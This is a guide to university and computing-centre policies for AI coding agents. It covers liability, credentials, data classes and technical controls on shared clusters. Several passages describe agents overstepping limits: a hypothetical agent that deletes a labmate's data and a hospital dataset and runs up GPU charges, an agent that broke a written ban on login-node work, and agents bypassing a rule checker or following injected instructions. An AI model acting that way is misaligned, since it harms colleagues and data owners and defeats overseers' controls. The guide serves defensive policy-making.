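If the agent deletes a colleague's simulation results, there is no contract for either statute to uphold, because nobody offered or accepted anything. E-SIGN also leaves people's other rights and obligations as they were, apart from rules requiring paper or a handwritten signature. The colleague would need some other ground for compensation, such as a promise to keep the data safe or a claim that the student was negligent. A court considering negligence might ask whether the student took reasonable precautions, whether the colleague should have kept a backup, and what the results were worth. It might also ask whether the university is liable for the student as its employee. The answers differ between states and still more between countries.

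A university can make its users accountable without either statute, because they accept the policy in return for access. That agreement is a firmer basis for the rule than a law about electronic orders.

### What cloud providers' terms add

Commercial providers can settle by contract what the statutes leave open, and Vercel has done so more explicitly than most. Research groups may use a service like Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, for a project's public pages. In June 2026 the company changed its *Terms of Service* to cover agents. Customers who give an outside tool access to their account now agree "to be legally bound by the actions taken on your behalf" by that tool, and to pay any charges the tool incurs. They also agree that the tool is an "electronic agent" under UETA. The contract thus provides the attribution that E-SIGN requires but doesn't supply.

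The terms treat Vercel's own AI functions differently from outside tools. Vercel's functions bind the customer when they act "in accordance with your settings," so if one ignored a setting, the customer could argue that the action was not binding. The sentence on outside tools has no such condition. If a researcher gives Claude Code a Vercel access key and forbids it to touch the live website, the researcher is bound even if the agent disobeys. The only limit is the phrase "on your behalf." A customer could argue that an agent obeying an attacker's hidden instructions was acting for the attacker, but would probably have to prove it.

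Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026), a page explaining the change to its terms, says customers are responsible for the access they grant, even if a tool runs up a large bill without their knowledge. The company adds that it cannot determine afterwards what a customer knew. The rule covers ordinary scripts as well as AI tools, so Vercel doesn't have to decide whether a program counts as an agent. In return, customers get a log of activity on their account and control over settings and access. The page also raises the question of who decides whether an action was within scope, but answers only that customers must review their settings.

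Vercel disclaims responsibility for any loss that connected tools cause and for losses from its own AI functions. The *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to contracts, shows the same sentence in the terms dated 19 October 2026. Vercel makes regular backups but requires customers to keep their own.

AWS uses broader language. Its customer agreement makes the customer responsible for nearly everything that happens under an account. The Responsible AI Policy for its AI services (AWS, 2025) adds that customers and their end users are responsible for "all decisions made, advice given, actions taken" with the help of those services, and for any failure to act. This wording doesn't divide the responsibility between customer and end user, which is a problem for a university. AWS can hold the university to its contract and leave it to settle matters with the student.

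The policy covers AWS's own AI services, including other companies' models that AWS provides, so it applies to a researcher who uses a Claude model through AWS. It does not cover the use of Claude Code by a researcher who subscribes directly from Anthropic, even if the agent works on files stored with AWS. The result is much the same, because AWS's general customer agreement covers whatever the agent does to those files.

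AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security duties between AWS and its customers. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and basic software, which it calls security "of" the cloud. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, including its data and the permissions it grants. AWS would therefore be responsible for a failed disk, and the customer for an agent that used valid permissions to delete everything on it. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* makes the same division for AWS's agent-hosting service, so customers keep these duties even when AWS hosts the agent. The model does not by itself decide who compensates whom, but it gives a good idea of how AWS would answer a complaint.

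Google Cloud's *Service Terms* make customers responsible for all their data, unless the agreement expressly provides otherwise or the law requires otherwise. The terms are stricter for features that Google labels as previews, experiments or early access, as it does with many new agent features at first. Google provides these features "as is", excludes them from its service guarantees, and limits its liability to $25,000 or the agreement's general limit, whichever is lower. It also advises against using them for personal data. A university that has negotiated good terms for Google Cloud should therefore check the label on each new agent feature before letting staff use it.

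Google's main contract may also have changed. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, the version of 12 October 2026 extends its usage restrictions to "AI Agents" and makes customers cover claims against Google that arise from breaches involving those agents. A model writes the site's summaries and nobody reads them before publication, so a university's lawyers should check the contract itself.

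### Following one loss down the chain

A hypothetical accident shows how these promises fit together. A university buys computing from AWS, charges each project for what it uses, and has a responsibility clause like FASRC's. A doctoral student asks a coding agent to clear out old test files from the lab's cloud storage. The agent deletes three years of a labmate's results and a dataset that a hospital supplied under a data use agreement. It then starts 20 GPU machines to recreate the results and leaves them running for 60 hours over a weekend. At $4 an hour each, the machines cost $4,800.

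| Who makes the promise | To whom | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| University | AWS | Paying for usage and answering for activity under the account |
| AWS | University | Protecting the infrastructure, but not the data from the customer's own tools |
| University | Hospital | Handling the dataset as the agreement requires |
| Principal investigator | University | Paying the project's computing charges |
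| Student | University | Answering for the agent, including data loss |
| University | Labmate | Nothing about these results |
| Student | Labmate | Nothing |

AWS bills the university for $4,800, and the university passes the charge to the PI's project, although the responsibility clause names only the student. AWS owes nothing for the lost files unless its own breach of contract caused the deletion, and its equipment carried out an authorised program's commands.

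The hospital's agreement is with the university, so it will complain to the university. If the hospital still has the original data, it may send another copy. If the agent also sent patient records to an outside model provider, the university has a much worse problem. Under a clause like FASRC's, the university can hold the student responsible for that breach, but it cannot tell the hospital to pursue the student instead.

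The labmate has probably lost the most, and nobody has promised them anything. Under terms like those of ACCESS, the labmate was responsible for backing up the data and used the system at their own risk. They could in theory bring a claim against the student, but few doctoral students could pay for three years of work.

The university also probably could not recover the $4,800 from the student. The clause makes her responsible, which gives the university grounds to discipline her, but it contains no promise to repay anything. If she is an employee, the law in many countries limits what an employer can recover for an honest mistake. A university that wants users to pay should say so explicitly and set a maximum. Most would do better to accept that the project will pay, since it usually will.

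If the student had signed up with Vercel herself, using her own card, she would be the customer and would owe the bill. She would also have agreed to cover claims against Vercel that result from her use of the service. If she had accepted the terms on the lab's behalf, she would have declared that she had authority to bind it, which a doctoral student rarely has. Universities can prevent much of this by giving each lab a centrally managed cloud account, so that nobody needs to use a personal card.

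For the ordinary case, a policy could use wording like this: "The account holder is responsible to the centre for what an AI agent does under the account, whether or not the account holder approved the action. In judging a breach, the centre will consider the precautions the account holder took. The project pays for the computing time and cloud services the agent uses, up to the limit set by the principal investigator. After an incident, the centre and the account holder will each keep their records for 90 days and show them to each other."

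This wording keeps the centres' simple rule and charges whoever would probably have paid anyway. It also gives PIs a reason to set a limit before somebody's agent starts 20 machines. The words "up to the limit" make the centre pay for anything above it, so a centre should include them only if its systems can stop an agent at the limit.

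## Deciding which credentials and data an agent may use

Users who answer for an agent need to know what it can reach, which is usually everything they can reach themselves. Linux, which nearly all clusters run, labels each program with the user ID (UID) of the person who started it and checks that UID whenever the program opens a file. An agent started from a researcher's login session runs under the researcher's UID, as does every command it issues. Unless the user confines the agent, for instance in a container, the system cannot prevent the agent from deleting a folder that the researcher is allowed to delete. Lentner describes the situation at Purdue as "same UID, same SSH, same blast radius", where the blast radius is how much damage one mistake can do.

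If a doctoral student asks an agent to tidy a plotting script, the agent needs only one folder, but her account also gives it access to the group's shared data and the saved login keys for two other clusters. If something goes wrong, the system's records show only her user ID, not whether she or the agent acted. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who did something.

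A rule on which credentials an agent may use has to cover more than passwords. A credential is anything that proves to a computer that a request comes from a particular user, such as a password, an API key, a private SSH key, or a token that a service issues after login and then accepts in place of the password.

### Who controls the machine

LUMI's terms of use prohibit sharing credentials, but such a rule doesn't settle whether giving an agent access counts as sharing. At LUMI, that depends on where the agent runs. Users break the rule if they give access to an agent on a system they do not control, but they may run one on their own workstation or on LUMI itself.

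The rule also covers MCP servers. An MCP server offers an agent a defined set of tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A user can start one on LUMI, where it waits for requests such as "list my jobs" and carries them out under the user's account.

| Set-up | Does LUMI allow it? | What the agent's host receives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the user's own laptop, where SSH keys are stored | Yes | Nothing leaves the user's machine except what the agent sends to its model |
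| Agent hosted by a website, with the user's password or key | No | A reusable credential |
| Agent on the user's own laptop, connected to an MCP server on LUMI | Yes | The use of the server's tools, on the user's machine |
| Agent hosted by a website, connected to an MCP server on LUMI | No | The use of the server's tools, but no key |

When a harness on the laptop runs a command over SSH, the SSH program uses the private key to log in, and the model receives only the output. The key stays on the laptop unless the agent opens the key file, which it can do as easily as any script can. The file's contents would then go to the model's provider with the next request. LUMI advises users to keep secrets out of paths an agent can access. A user can do this by unlocking the key before starting the agent and then denying the agent access to the folder that holds the key.

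An agent hosted by a website is different because the user has to hand over the credential, which is credential sharing in the ordinary sense. LUMI's examples are Claude's web version and Replit, an online programming service. Once the company has the credential, its system could log in while the user's laptop is switched off, and the user cannot check how many copies exist.

Connecting a laptop agent to an MCP server on LUMI adds little risk, since the agent could already run commands over SSH. Users are most likely to get the last set-up wrong. They start the server themselves and the website never receives a password or key, so they could honestly believe they have shared nothing. But a system they don't control can now run commands under their account. A policy that prohibits only "sharing passwords or keys" would not cover this, so anyone who borrows LUMI's rule should copy both halves.

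The test has limits. In all four set-ups, the model usually runs on a company's servers and chooses the commands, and prompt injection works just as well against an agent on a laptop as against one on a website. In the permitted set-ups, the user keeps the key and the ability to stop the program, which is a worthwhile benefit from a rule this easy to apply.

LUMI's guide is unclear about some machines, such as a virtual server that a researcher rents from a cloud provider and administers alone. Its main rule covers systems "that you do not control", which might allow this server, but the guide then defines a third-party system as anything other than the user's workstation or LUMI, which would exclude it. The guide is also unclear about an agent that runs on a university's own cluster and sends jobs to LUMI. A centre could resolve most of these cases by also allowing machines that the user's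 institution manages.

### Sessions, model accounts and typed secrets

When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a small piece of data, which the site then accepts instead of the password for the next few hours. An agent in that browser can use the open session without seeing the password. If the browser runs on the user's own laptop, the agent would pass LUMI's test.

Wharton's proposed policy would ban users from lending an agent a login session under PennKey, Penn's common login, whether the agent gets in "through computer use mechanisms or otherwise". The stricter rule makes sense because a university login opens far more than a cluster account does. For sensitive systems, Wharton would also require users to authenticate again even during an open session, as the university already does for Workday and some other systems. An agent that reaches such a system by mistake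 then cannot enter without the user's help, but a user who wants to let it in can still type the password for it.

FASRC's ban on personal accounts and API keys concerns a different credential, the one that connects the agent to its model. The ban is probably there because a personal account puts the work under terms the researcher accepted alone, instead of those the university negotiated for its own accounts. Read literally, the wording could ban every API key, but FASRC links to guidelines for an OpenAI key under a Harvard agreement, so it presumably means only personal keys.

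Researchers can easily break this rule by accident. The Kempner Institute tells them to sign in to Claude Code through Harvard's login and not to set the variable in which many people store an Anthropic API key. If the variable is set, the program may use that key instead of the Harvard login, and it always does so in the mode meant for batch jobs. A researcher who saved a personal key a year ago could therefore use the Harvard login in interactive sessions but unknowingly use the personal key in batch jobs.

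Users also give agents secrets by typing them into the conversation. NIST points out that an agent can ask its user for more information during a task, and could ask for a password in the same way. The Model Context Protocol warns developers against this, but that warning doesn't protect a user who has become used to answering an agent's harmless questions. The safest rule for users is never to type a password, key or login code into a conversation with an agent, whatever the reason given.

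LUMI warns that agents often put short programs directly into a command, where other users of a shared node may be able to read them, along with any secrets they contain, such as API keys. LUMI also advises against giving agents credentials for Git, the program researchers use to track and publish code. It recommends that users ask the agent which Git commands to run and then run them themselves.

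### A separate identity for the agent

These rules control how an agent gains access, but they still leave it with all of the user's rights. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates the agent. The usual way to do this is delegation, in which a user gives an agent part of their access for a limited time.

Suppose an agent needs to read one project's results and submit jobs until 7 a.m. The user logs in to the university's authorisation server, reviews the access the agent has requested and approves it. The server issues a token that names the user, the agent, the permitted actions, the service that should accept it and its expiry time. The agent attaches the token to each request. If the agent asks to delete a folder, the service refuses because the token doesn't permit it. The token stops working at 7 a.m.,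 or earlier if the user or staff cancel it, and the records show that the agent acted for the user.

Most of the parts of such a system exist. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists several standards that could support it. OAuth covers issuing tokens, and OpenID Connect adds information about who logged in. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM can create and remove identities across many systems at once.

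A token is safer than a fixed API key, which usually gives access to a whole service and doesn't prove who is using it. But an ordinary token also works for anyone who steals it. NIST therefore recommends short lifetimes and points to the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession extension, which makes a stolen token useless without a matching key. Another specification, still in development, is meant to ensure that when one agent delegates to another, the second gets no more access than it needs.

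Wharton has turned these ideas into requirements that a university could adopt. Each system that admits agents would offer an MCP interface that gives an agent at most a subset of the user's access. The agent would lose that access when the user does. The university does not have most of these interfaces yet, and Wharton describes the one for Canvas as hypothetical.

Delegation also does not stop an agent from using its permissions badly, for example by submitting 40 useless jobs with a token that allows 40 jobs. Booth and colleagues ask how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, but they offer no answer. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more, which leads to approval fatigue.

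Clusters pose a further difficulty because Linux checks numeric user IDs, not tokens. A centre can put a service in front of the cluster that checks the token and then acts for the agent. Or it can give the agent a second account, with its own user ID, that can read the project's data but write only to one working folder. The second option needs no new technology, and many centres could try it this year. The main obstacle may be their own rules, since NERSC allows one individual per username and Maine treats service accounts as exceptions. A centre that tries this should make the second account traceable to one person and close it when that person leaves.

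Lentner asks how a centre would move from shared identities to separate ones, and whether it should run one MCP server per user or a hosted service that accepts delegated tokens. Purdue's MCP server for its clusters can run either way, but by default it runs on the user's computer and logs in with the user's existing SSH access, so Purdue has no new service to maintain. A hosted service could distinguish agents from people, but it could also act for every researcher who used it, so a break-in would be far worse than the theft of one laptop. A token's limits also need care. Most of the tools on Purdue's server are narrow, such as checking a job, but one runs any command, so a token that covered all of them would hardly limit the agent.

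### Designs that keep the keys from the model

*Diamond Agent*, a research system, tries to let an agent use clusters without giving the model any credentials. It places a service between the agent and the clusters. The user authorises a program on each cluster, called a Globus Compute endpoint, to accept work. When the agent asks the service to run a task, the service checks the user's authorisation, the remaining credit and the site's rules before submitting it. SSH keys and tokens stay with the service, and the agent receives only results.

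This protects the keys the service handles, but not those in the user's home directory on the cluster. *Diamond Agent* does not confine the code it submits, so a job written by the agent can open any file the user can. If a job printed an SSH key, the agent would receive the key in the job's output.

LUMI's rule would also be awkward to apply to this design. An endpoint that the user starts on the cluster is arguably the kind of server the rule refers to, so an agent on the user's laptop could use it but an agent hosted elsewhere could not. *Diamond Agent* supports both kinds of agent. Its evaluation used four American systems, so LUMI's rule did not apply.

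*ASCEND* needs no central service. The harness runs on the researcher's laptop, and the remote model proposes commands but holds no credentials. The researcher logs in once with a password and a second factor, and the agent reuses that connection for up to eight hours because a new confirmation for every command would make the system unusable. A second factor is meant to show that the account holder is present, but here it confirms this only at login. A centre that allows this should at least tell users to close the connection when they stop supervising the agent.

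The local agent also keeps all the rights of the researcher's account. *ASCEND* includes a program that checks job requests against the site's rules. In a test, it rejected 29 of 30 deliberately bad requests and held the other for approval, though it also refused 3 of 14 legitimate ones. These results are encouraging for an early version, but using the checker is optional. The agent can submit jobs with the ordinary command instead, and it did so in all four cases that *ASCEND* reports. A policy writer should therefore not take the true statement that "the model holds no credentials" to mean that the agent has limited access.

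### The state of NIST's work

There is no finished federal standard to copy yet. Booth and colleagues published the concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Galluzzo (2026) reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on 10 November. At that point, the project to demonstrate agent identities with commercial products was still only planned.

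Smaller pieces have progressed. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply to people's tokens as well as agents'. On 27 October, NIST continued its series of blog posts with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI", which is useful to know when searching for it.

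The eventual guide may not fit universities well. Booth and colleagues restrict the first phase to agents that an organisation controls and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A student's personal agent in Canvas is much closer to an external agent. Their three possible uses are office work, security and software development, and none involves shared research computers. In its response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members work on identity systems, said the technology is less mature than its users expect.

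A centre can write a rule now that will still apply after these changes: "An agent may use your account only from a computer that you or your institution controls, or from the cluster itself. It may not read your passwords, private keys or login codes. You may not connect an agent hosted elsewhere to the cluster by any route, including through a server you run. If the centre offers separate accounts or limited tokens for agents, you must use those instead of your own login."

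### What leaves the cluster when a model reads a file

Protecting credentials does not stop an agent from sending sensitive data elsewhere. If a researcher asks an agent why a script fails on a table of patients, the agent may run a command that displays the first ten rows. The harness then includes that output in its next request to the model, which puts the ten patients' details on a company's servers although nobody uploaded a file. Because the harness resends the conversation with each request, the rows may be sent many times.

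Researchers who would never send a data table to an outside provider may not think about the other sensitive information an agent sees. A program that cannot convert a value often prints that value in its error message, and a file name may include a participant's initials. LUMI lists code, file contents, error messages and secrets among the things that may reach an outside provider.

Running the agent on a laptop does not keep cluster data from the provider, because the data travels from the cluster to the laptop and then to the provider. The agent's location is therefore a reasonable test for credentials but a poor one for data. Fred Hutch bars AI extensions in an editor connected to its cluster over SSH, because they may contact outside services from the cluster. An agent that runs on the laptop and sends commands over SSH does not contact outside services from the cluster, but the provider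 still receives the same data. Fred Hutch's broader ban on tools that contact outside servers probably covers this case, but a rule based on where the data ends up would clearly cover it.

### Rules based on classes of data

Most universities already sort their data by sensitivity, and the simplest data rule for agents uses those classes. According to the Kempner Institute, FASRC at Harvard permits generative AI tools on the cluster only for Level 1 data, which is public or invented material. Most unpublished research code, data and results are Level 2, and researchers may show those to a cloud agent only if their school has a suitable contract with the provider.

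Without such a contract, the rule excludes most of what people do on a research cluster. A student who asks Claude Code to fix an unpublished analysis script is already using data above Level 1. The student must sign in with the Harvard account and also ask whether the school's contract covers that account for Level 2 data. Few will ask, and the school knows the answer, so it should publish it beside the sign-in instructions.

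Wharton's more detailed scheme combines the class of data with the kind of agent service. The third class in its table contains personally identifiable information and student records protected by the federal law FERPA.

| Kind of service | Low | Moderate | Moderate, with personal data or student records | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial account | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
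| Protected Penn account | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited, with a condition | Prohibited |
| Protected account that retains nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

The rows describe accounts, so the same product can appear in more than one row. A lecturer who wants an agent to go through the class list in Canvas could not use a personal ChatGPT subscription, and could use Penn's own version of ChatGPT only if it kept no copy of the list. Nobody could tell these accounts apart by looking at the program, so Wharton would have users confirm that they are connecting from the university's version. This relies on users' honesty, and Wharton accepts that a system should block all agents if the risk of a wrong connection is too high.

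The condition in the middle row concerns the right to be forgotten. European and Californian privacy laws let people ask an organisation to delete their data. If a service keeps prompts for a month and a student's request arrives on the second day, the university cannot fully comply until the month is over. Under Wharton's footnote, the prohibition applies only if the university needs to delete data faster than that. Elsewhere in the guidelines, Wharton unconditionally requires services that retain nothing for this class of data. A university that copies the table should choose one version, and the unconditional one is easier to explain.

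The table covers only data that a university system offers to agents through an MCP interface, and the guidelines as a whole exclude local use that doesn't involve several systems. A researcher whose coding agent reads one folder on a laptop may therefore fall outside the guidelines, even though the model's provider receives the folder's contents. Computing centres could use the same table but would need to apply it to every file an agent can open.

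### Stricter limits at LUMI and Fred Hutch

LUMI has no table and no exception for contracts. Users must never process sensitive or confidential data with an agent, and they must not give it access to other users' personal data. The first rule applies even to an agent whose model runs entirely on LUMI and sends nothing outside. That would be broader than necessary if outside providers were the only concern, but LUMI also warns that an agent may expose data to other users on shared nodes, which a local model would not prevent.

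Fred Hutch bans agents from making outside connections, even to check for updates or synchronise in the background. Users may not send even test data from the cluster to a public AI service without a documented exception. Staff should request an internal AI review before using protected or restricted data, even with a model that runs entirely on the cluster.

Fred Hutch bans any use of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The ban covers the company's models as well as its website, even though a model running offline on the cluster sends no data out. The centre cites surveillance and security concerns and bans by governments and other institutions, so the software's origin matters there regardless of where the data goes.

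Researchers can combine the two centres' advice into a routine for sensitive data. LUMI recommends synthetic data, so the researcher invents 100 rows with the same columns as the real table and lets the agent write and debug the program on those. Fred Hutch allows AI-written code to run on sensitive data once the researcher has reviewed the code and removed any connection to the AI tool. The researcher then runs the program on the real table without the agent and doesn't give the agent access to the output, since a log can contain rows from that table.

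This routine makes both debugging and review slower. Invented rows are usually tidier than real ones, so the program may fail on real data because of something like a missing date, and the researcher has to describe the error without pasting it. Review takes time because Fred Hutch expects researchers to understand what every line does, which is realistic for a short script but probably not for a thousand lines. A local model avoids the debugging problem because researchers can show it the real error, but somebody has to provide the GPUs to run it.

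### What the provider keeps

A provider can leave prompts out of training and still store them, where an attacker might find them or a court might demand them. People often ask only whether the provider trains its models on their data. Wharton requires a contract that rules out training and a review of the service before anyone uses Moderate or more sensitive data with it, even if the provider states that it does not train on customers' data.

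LUMI leaves it to users to check how a provider retains their data, and advises them to read the provider's privacy policy before their first session. This is reasonable advice for public code but a weak safeguard for anything else, because terms can change after that session and differ between accounts with the same company. The public privacy policy may not apply to the university's account.

Buyers also have to read cloud platforms' promises closely. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* says that neither AWS nor the companies whose models it offers can see customers' prompts and responses on its Bedrock service. If a customer switches on logging, the logs are encrypted with keys that the customer manages. A university that does this creates its own store of prompts and has to decide how long to keep it. AWS's promise applies only to Bedrock. If a researcher uses the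 same model through a personal subscription, the terms they accepted for that subscription apply instead.

The university's purchasing office is in a much better position to check all this than individual researchers. For each approved service, it could publish the type of account, the classes of data it covers, how long the provider keeps prompts, whether the provider's staff can read them, and the date of the last check. Unlisted services would be for public data only. Wharton also wants a review when a service adds new features, since these may store data that the old ones did not.

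Even if the contract stops the provider from keeping any data, Claude Code saves its conversations locally, and those ten patients' data will remain in them after the project has deleted the original table. If a hospital's agreement requires the university to destroy the data by a certain date, the researcher has to find and delete these conversations too. Until then, they should be kept in the same protected storage as the table.

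## Setting technical limits on the shared machine

Most of the rules on credentials and data depend on users remembering them during a task. A computing centre can also control agents on its cluster by writing instructions for them to read, and by setting limits that the operating system or scheduler enforces regardless of what users and agents do.

The rule against heavy work on login nodes exists in all three forms. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), asks users to have their agents send long compilations and test suites to a batch node. Purdue RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Negishi* includes the same rule in a file that agents on the Negishi cluster can read. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) enforces the rule with technical limits. In the example in its *Fair Usage of Shared Resources*, the login node allows at most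 60 minutes of processor time and 1,000 threads, the parallel strands of work that a program starts. A user can overlook NCAR's request and an agent can disregard Purdue's file, but neither can exceed the CSCS limits.

Published policies on agents consist mostly of requests and instructions. CHTC asks users to review commands and suggests lines for an instruction file, but mentions no technical limit. FASRC and Aalto University say, in nearly the same words, that they may introduce automatic controls if agents become disruptive.

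This understates what the machines enforce, because many centres limited their login nodes before agents arrived and don't repeat those limits in their advice on agents. A May 2026 draft of LUMI's agent guide is an exception, telling users that limits on processors, memory and running time already apply and that staff will tighten them if the login nodes become slow. Elsewhere, users often can't tell which rules the system will enforce.

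### Where agents may run

Centres disagree most visibly about login nodes. The draft LUMI guide explains that these machines are poorly suited to agents because more than 100 people share one at busy times. Each person then has about one processor core and 10 GB of memory, much less than on a recent laptop.

| Centre | May agents run on login nodes? | What the centre adds |
|---|---|---|
| MIT CSAIL | No | A script kills them on the Slurm login node |
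| Kempner Institute | No | Instructions for starting a small job instead |
| Discoverer | Unsupported, at the user's own risk | Strict limits on processors and memory |
| Stanford | Advised against, except for light work | Ready-installed agents for use in jobs |
| Duke | Agents' commands should not run there | A proxy that sends them to a compute node |
| FASRC | Yes, in limited numbers | Possible automatic controls later |
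| Aalto University | Yes, on a separate server | Possible automatic controls later |
| NERSC | Yes, in most cases, for small programs | Advice on sandboxes |
| NCAR | Yes, for light work | A command that runs one heavy step as a job |
| Purdue RCAC | Yes, for light work | Context files, and a recommendation to use a laptop |
| USC CARC | Yes, for light work | A check that blocks heavy commands |

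FASRC's rule is the hardest to follow because it gives no number, so someone running four agents could honestly claim to have limited them. The Kempner rule for the same cluster is clearer. Users run the agent in an interactive job with four processors and 16 GB of memory, and request a GPU only if the agent will run GPU code.

Aalto's separate login server is a good compromise. If agents overload it, people on the ordinary login node can still edit files and submit jobs. Staff can also set different limits on the two machines and assume that anyone who connects to the new server is using a coding tool. But both servers presumably use the cluster's shared storage and scheduler, so the arrangement doesn't prevent excessive file searches or queue queries. It also works only if users change the address in their editor.

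Duke's *Access via AI Agents* describes a proxy for agents that run on a laptop. The user adds a new host name to the SSH settings. When the agent connects to that name, the proxy finds or starts a Slurm job and passes the connection to the compute node, so the user doesn't have to remember to request one. The job ends after eight hours at most, and a watchdog program normally ends it about 45 minutes after the last command. However, the agent learns the new name from an instruction file, and nothing in the set-up prevents it from connecting to the login node's ordinary address.

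Moving agents to compute nodes doesn't suit every cluster. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, discourages it on its GPU cluster, where it bills 0.25 units a minute for each gigabyte of memory and 1 unit a minute for a whole GPU. At those rates, the small job that the Kempner Institute recommends would use about 4.1 units a minute, almost entirely for memory. Two hours would use about 497 units, more than the GPU charge for eight GPU-hours, while every GPU on the node might be idle. Discoverer therefore wants agents to stay on laptops and connect only to submit jobs, check them and manage files.

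Stanford's *AI coding agents*, a guide to the university's Sherlock cluster, recommends running anything beyond light work as a job. Several agents are ready to load on the cluster. A centre with plenty of ordinary processors can copy this approach or the Kempner rule. A centre that has only GPU nodes should probably follow Discoverer or set up a server like Aalto's.

### What instruction files achieve

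An instruction file gives a model facts about the cluster that it would otherwise guess. Purdue RCAC puts these files in `/etc/agents.d` on Negishi's login and compute nodes. They state that the GPUs are AMD models, three to a node, and that every job needs an account, a partition and a time limit. They also include warnings about mistakes that models apparently make often, such as using "standby" as an account name when it is a class of job priority. A program generates the files from Purdue's user guide, so staff can update both together.

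An agent with information about the machine's partitions will submit fewer jobs that fail immediately, which saves the user time and reduces the load on the scheduler.

The files also prohibit agents from starting endless background processes, deleting folders recursively without confirmation, or cancelling jobs in bulk without asking. CHTC's suggested boundaries are shorter and belong in the user's own project folder. Among other things, they prohibit checking the queue in loops and changing files outside the project. Under Aalto's model rules, an agent should ask before it submits or cancels a job, and suggest Git commands for the user to run.

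On NCAR's storage, a search from a high-level folder slows the file system for everyone. NCAR's sample instruction file therefore forbids the agent to search at or above eight named folders and requires it to limit the depth of each search below them. Technical limits on file operations are hard to set, as Zheng and colleagues argue, so a written instruction may be the best tool available for now.

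NCAR advises users to keep the file short, but its sample has 18 rules before the user adds any for the project. Aalto's approach helps here by splitting the rules into a list about the cluster, which applies to every session, and a second short list about one project.

### Why instruction files are not a barrier

An instruction file reaches the model as text, together with the user's request, error messages and whatever else the agent has read. The model usually follows it, but the operating system does not check that it does. If a job has failed three times and the task requires a result, running the program directly on the login node may look like the obvious solution. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* broke this kind of written ban. Arizona refuses to count prompts as oversight because a model can break written instructions in this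 way.

Some agents never read the file. Lentner describes Purdue's files as context that "every agent inherits", but Purdue's own guide tells users to set up their harness to load them. Purdue also recommends running the agent on a laptop, but the harness then looks for instruction files there and won't find `/etc/agents.d` unless the user arranges it. On the University of Southern California's clusters, the installed versions of Claude Code and Codex load the centre's rules automatically, which is more reliable.

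The centres mostly acknowledge this. CHTC writes that its suggested file is no substitute for reviewing what the agent does, and Aalto writes that an agent's configuration "does not make it safe by itself". USC CARC calls its rules file guidance rather than a hard stop. None of them reports how often agents follow these instructions, so a policy writer has little basis for estimating how many incidents a file will prevent.

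Instruction files work especially well when they explain a limit that the system already enforces. At MIT CSAIL, the program sshguard blocks any computer that repeatedly fails to log in. The first block lasts two minutes and each later one lasts twice as long as the previous one, so the tenth lasts about 17 hours. An agent that treats a failed login as a temporary fault can keep retrying and set off the first few blocks while its user is away. Colleagues who share the same network address lose access too. Under CSAIL's sample file, the agent should stop after one failure and ask the user to log in again. This avoids the block, and sshguard still protects the login service if the agent ignores the instruction.

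### Settings that users can change

A harness has its own permission settings, which are stronger than an instruction file because the harness checks them before it acts. Whether they count as an enforced limit depends on who can change them.

Purdue published settings for five agent harnesses and described them as enforced on its clusters. According to Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*, the centre withdrew them after testing. Users install and configure their own harnesses, which a system-wide settings file doesn't reliably control. Purdue's etiquette rules had told users that the published settings deny the most dangerous operations, so anyone who relied on them now has to set up that protection themselves.

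At USC CARC, by contrast, administrators own the settings files for Claude Code and Codex, so users can't loosen the settings in the supported versions. The settings prevent agents from reading private SSH keys and turn off the mode that skips approval. A program called a hook also inspects each proposed command and blocks it, allows it or asks the user. On a login node, the hook blocks parallel programs and tells the agent to use a Slurm job. It also blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's folder, even if the file permissions would allow them.

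The staff tested the hook with hundreds of invented commands, then gave the agents more than 60 realistic tasks during a maintenance period. That is more testing than the other centres describe, though the centre gives no error rates.

Users can still install their own copy of the program without the hook, as USC CARC acknowledges, and preventing that would take network and credential controls. The hook also checks only the command, not everything the command will do. Suppose an agent writes `tidy.py`, a script that deletes old results, and runs it on a login node. The prompt shows the user only `python tidy.py`. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about such filters and want them combined with operating-system restrictions.

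The University of Utah CHPC's *Coding Agents* suggests another way to deal with private copies, which is to have users load agents from the centre's own software modules. These have extra safeguards, and the centre expects to make using them compulsory. The page, last updated in May, also bars agents from running commands without explicit approval. Unless the centre blocks other copies, a rule requiring the modules would still depend on users complying, but most people will probably use a program that is already installed and works.

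Purdue is right that such settings can't contain a determined user, but they can prevent many accidents. Accidents are the main worry with researchers who have good reason to protect their own data. A centre with the staff to maintain a hook like USC's should consider one, as long as it doesn't tell users that the hook will catch everything.

### The difference between a sandbox and an approval prompt

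NERSC distinguishes between an agent's sandbox and its approval policy. The sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, such as which files it can change and whether it can use the network, while the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for permission.

Suppose a student's agent is working in a folder called `plots` and tries to delete the group's shared data. If a sandbox allows changes only in `plots`, the deletion fails, even if the student has turned off all approval prompts. With prompts but no sandbox, the deletion succeeds if the student clicks "yes" without reading. With both, the agent can edit files in `plots` without interrupting the student, but it has to ask before changing anything outside that folder.

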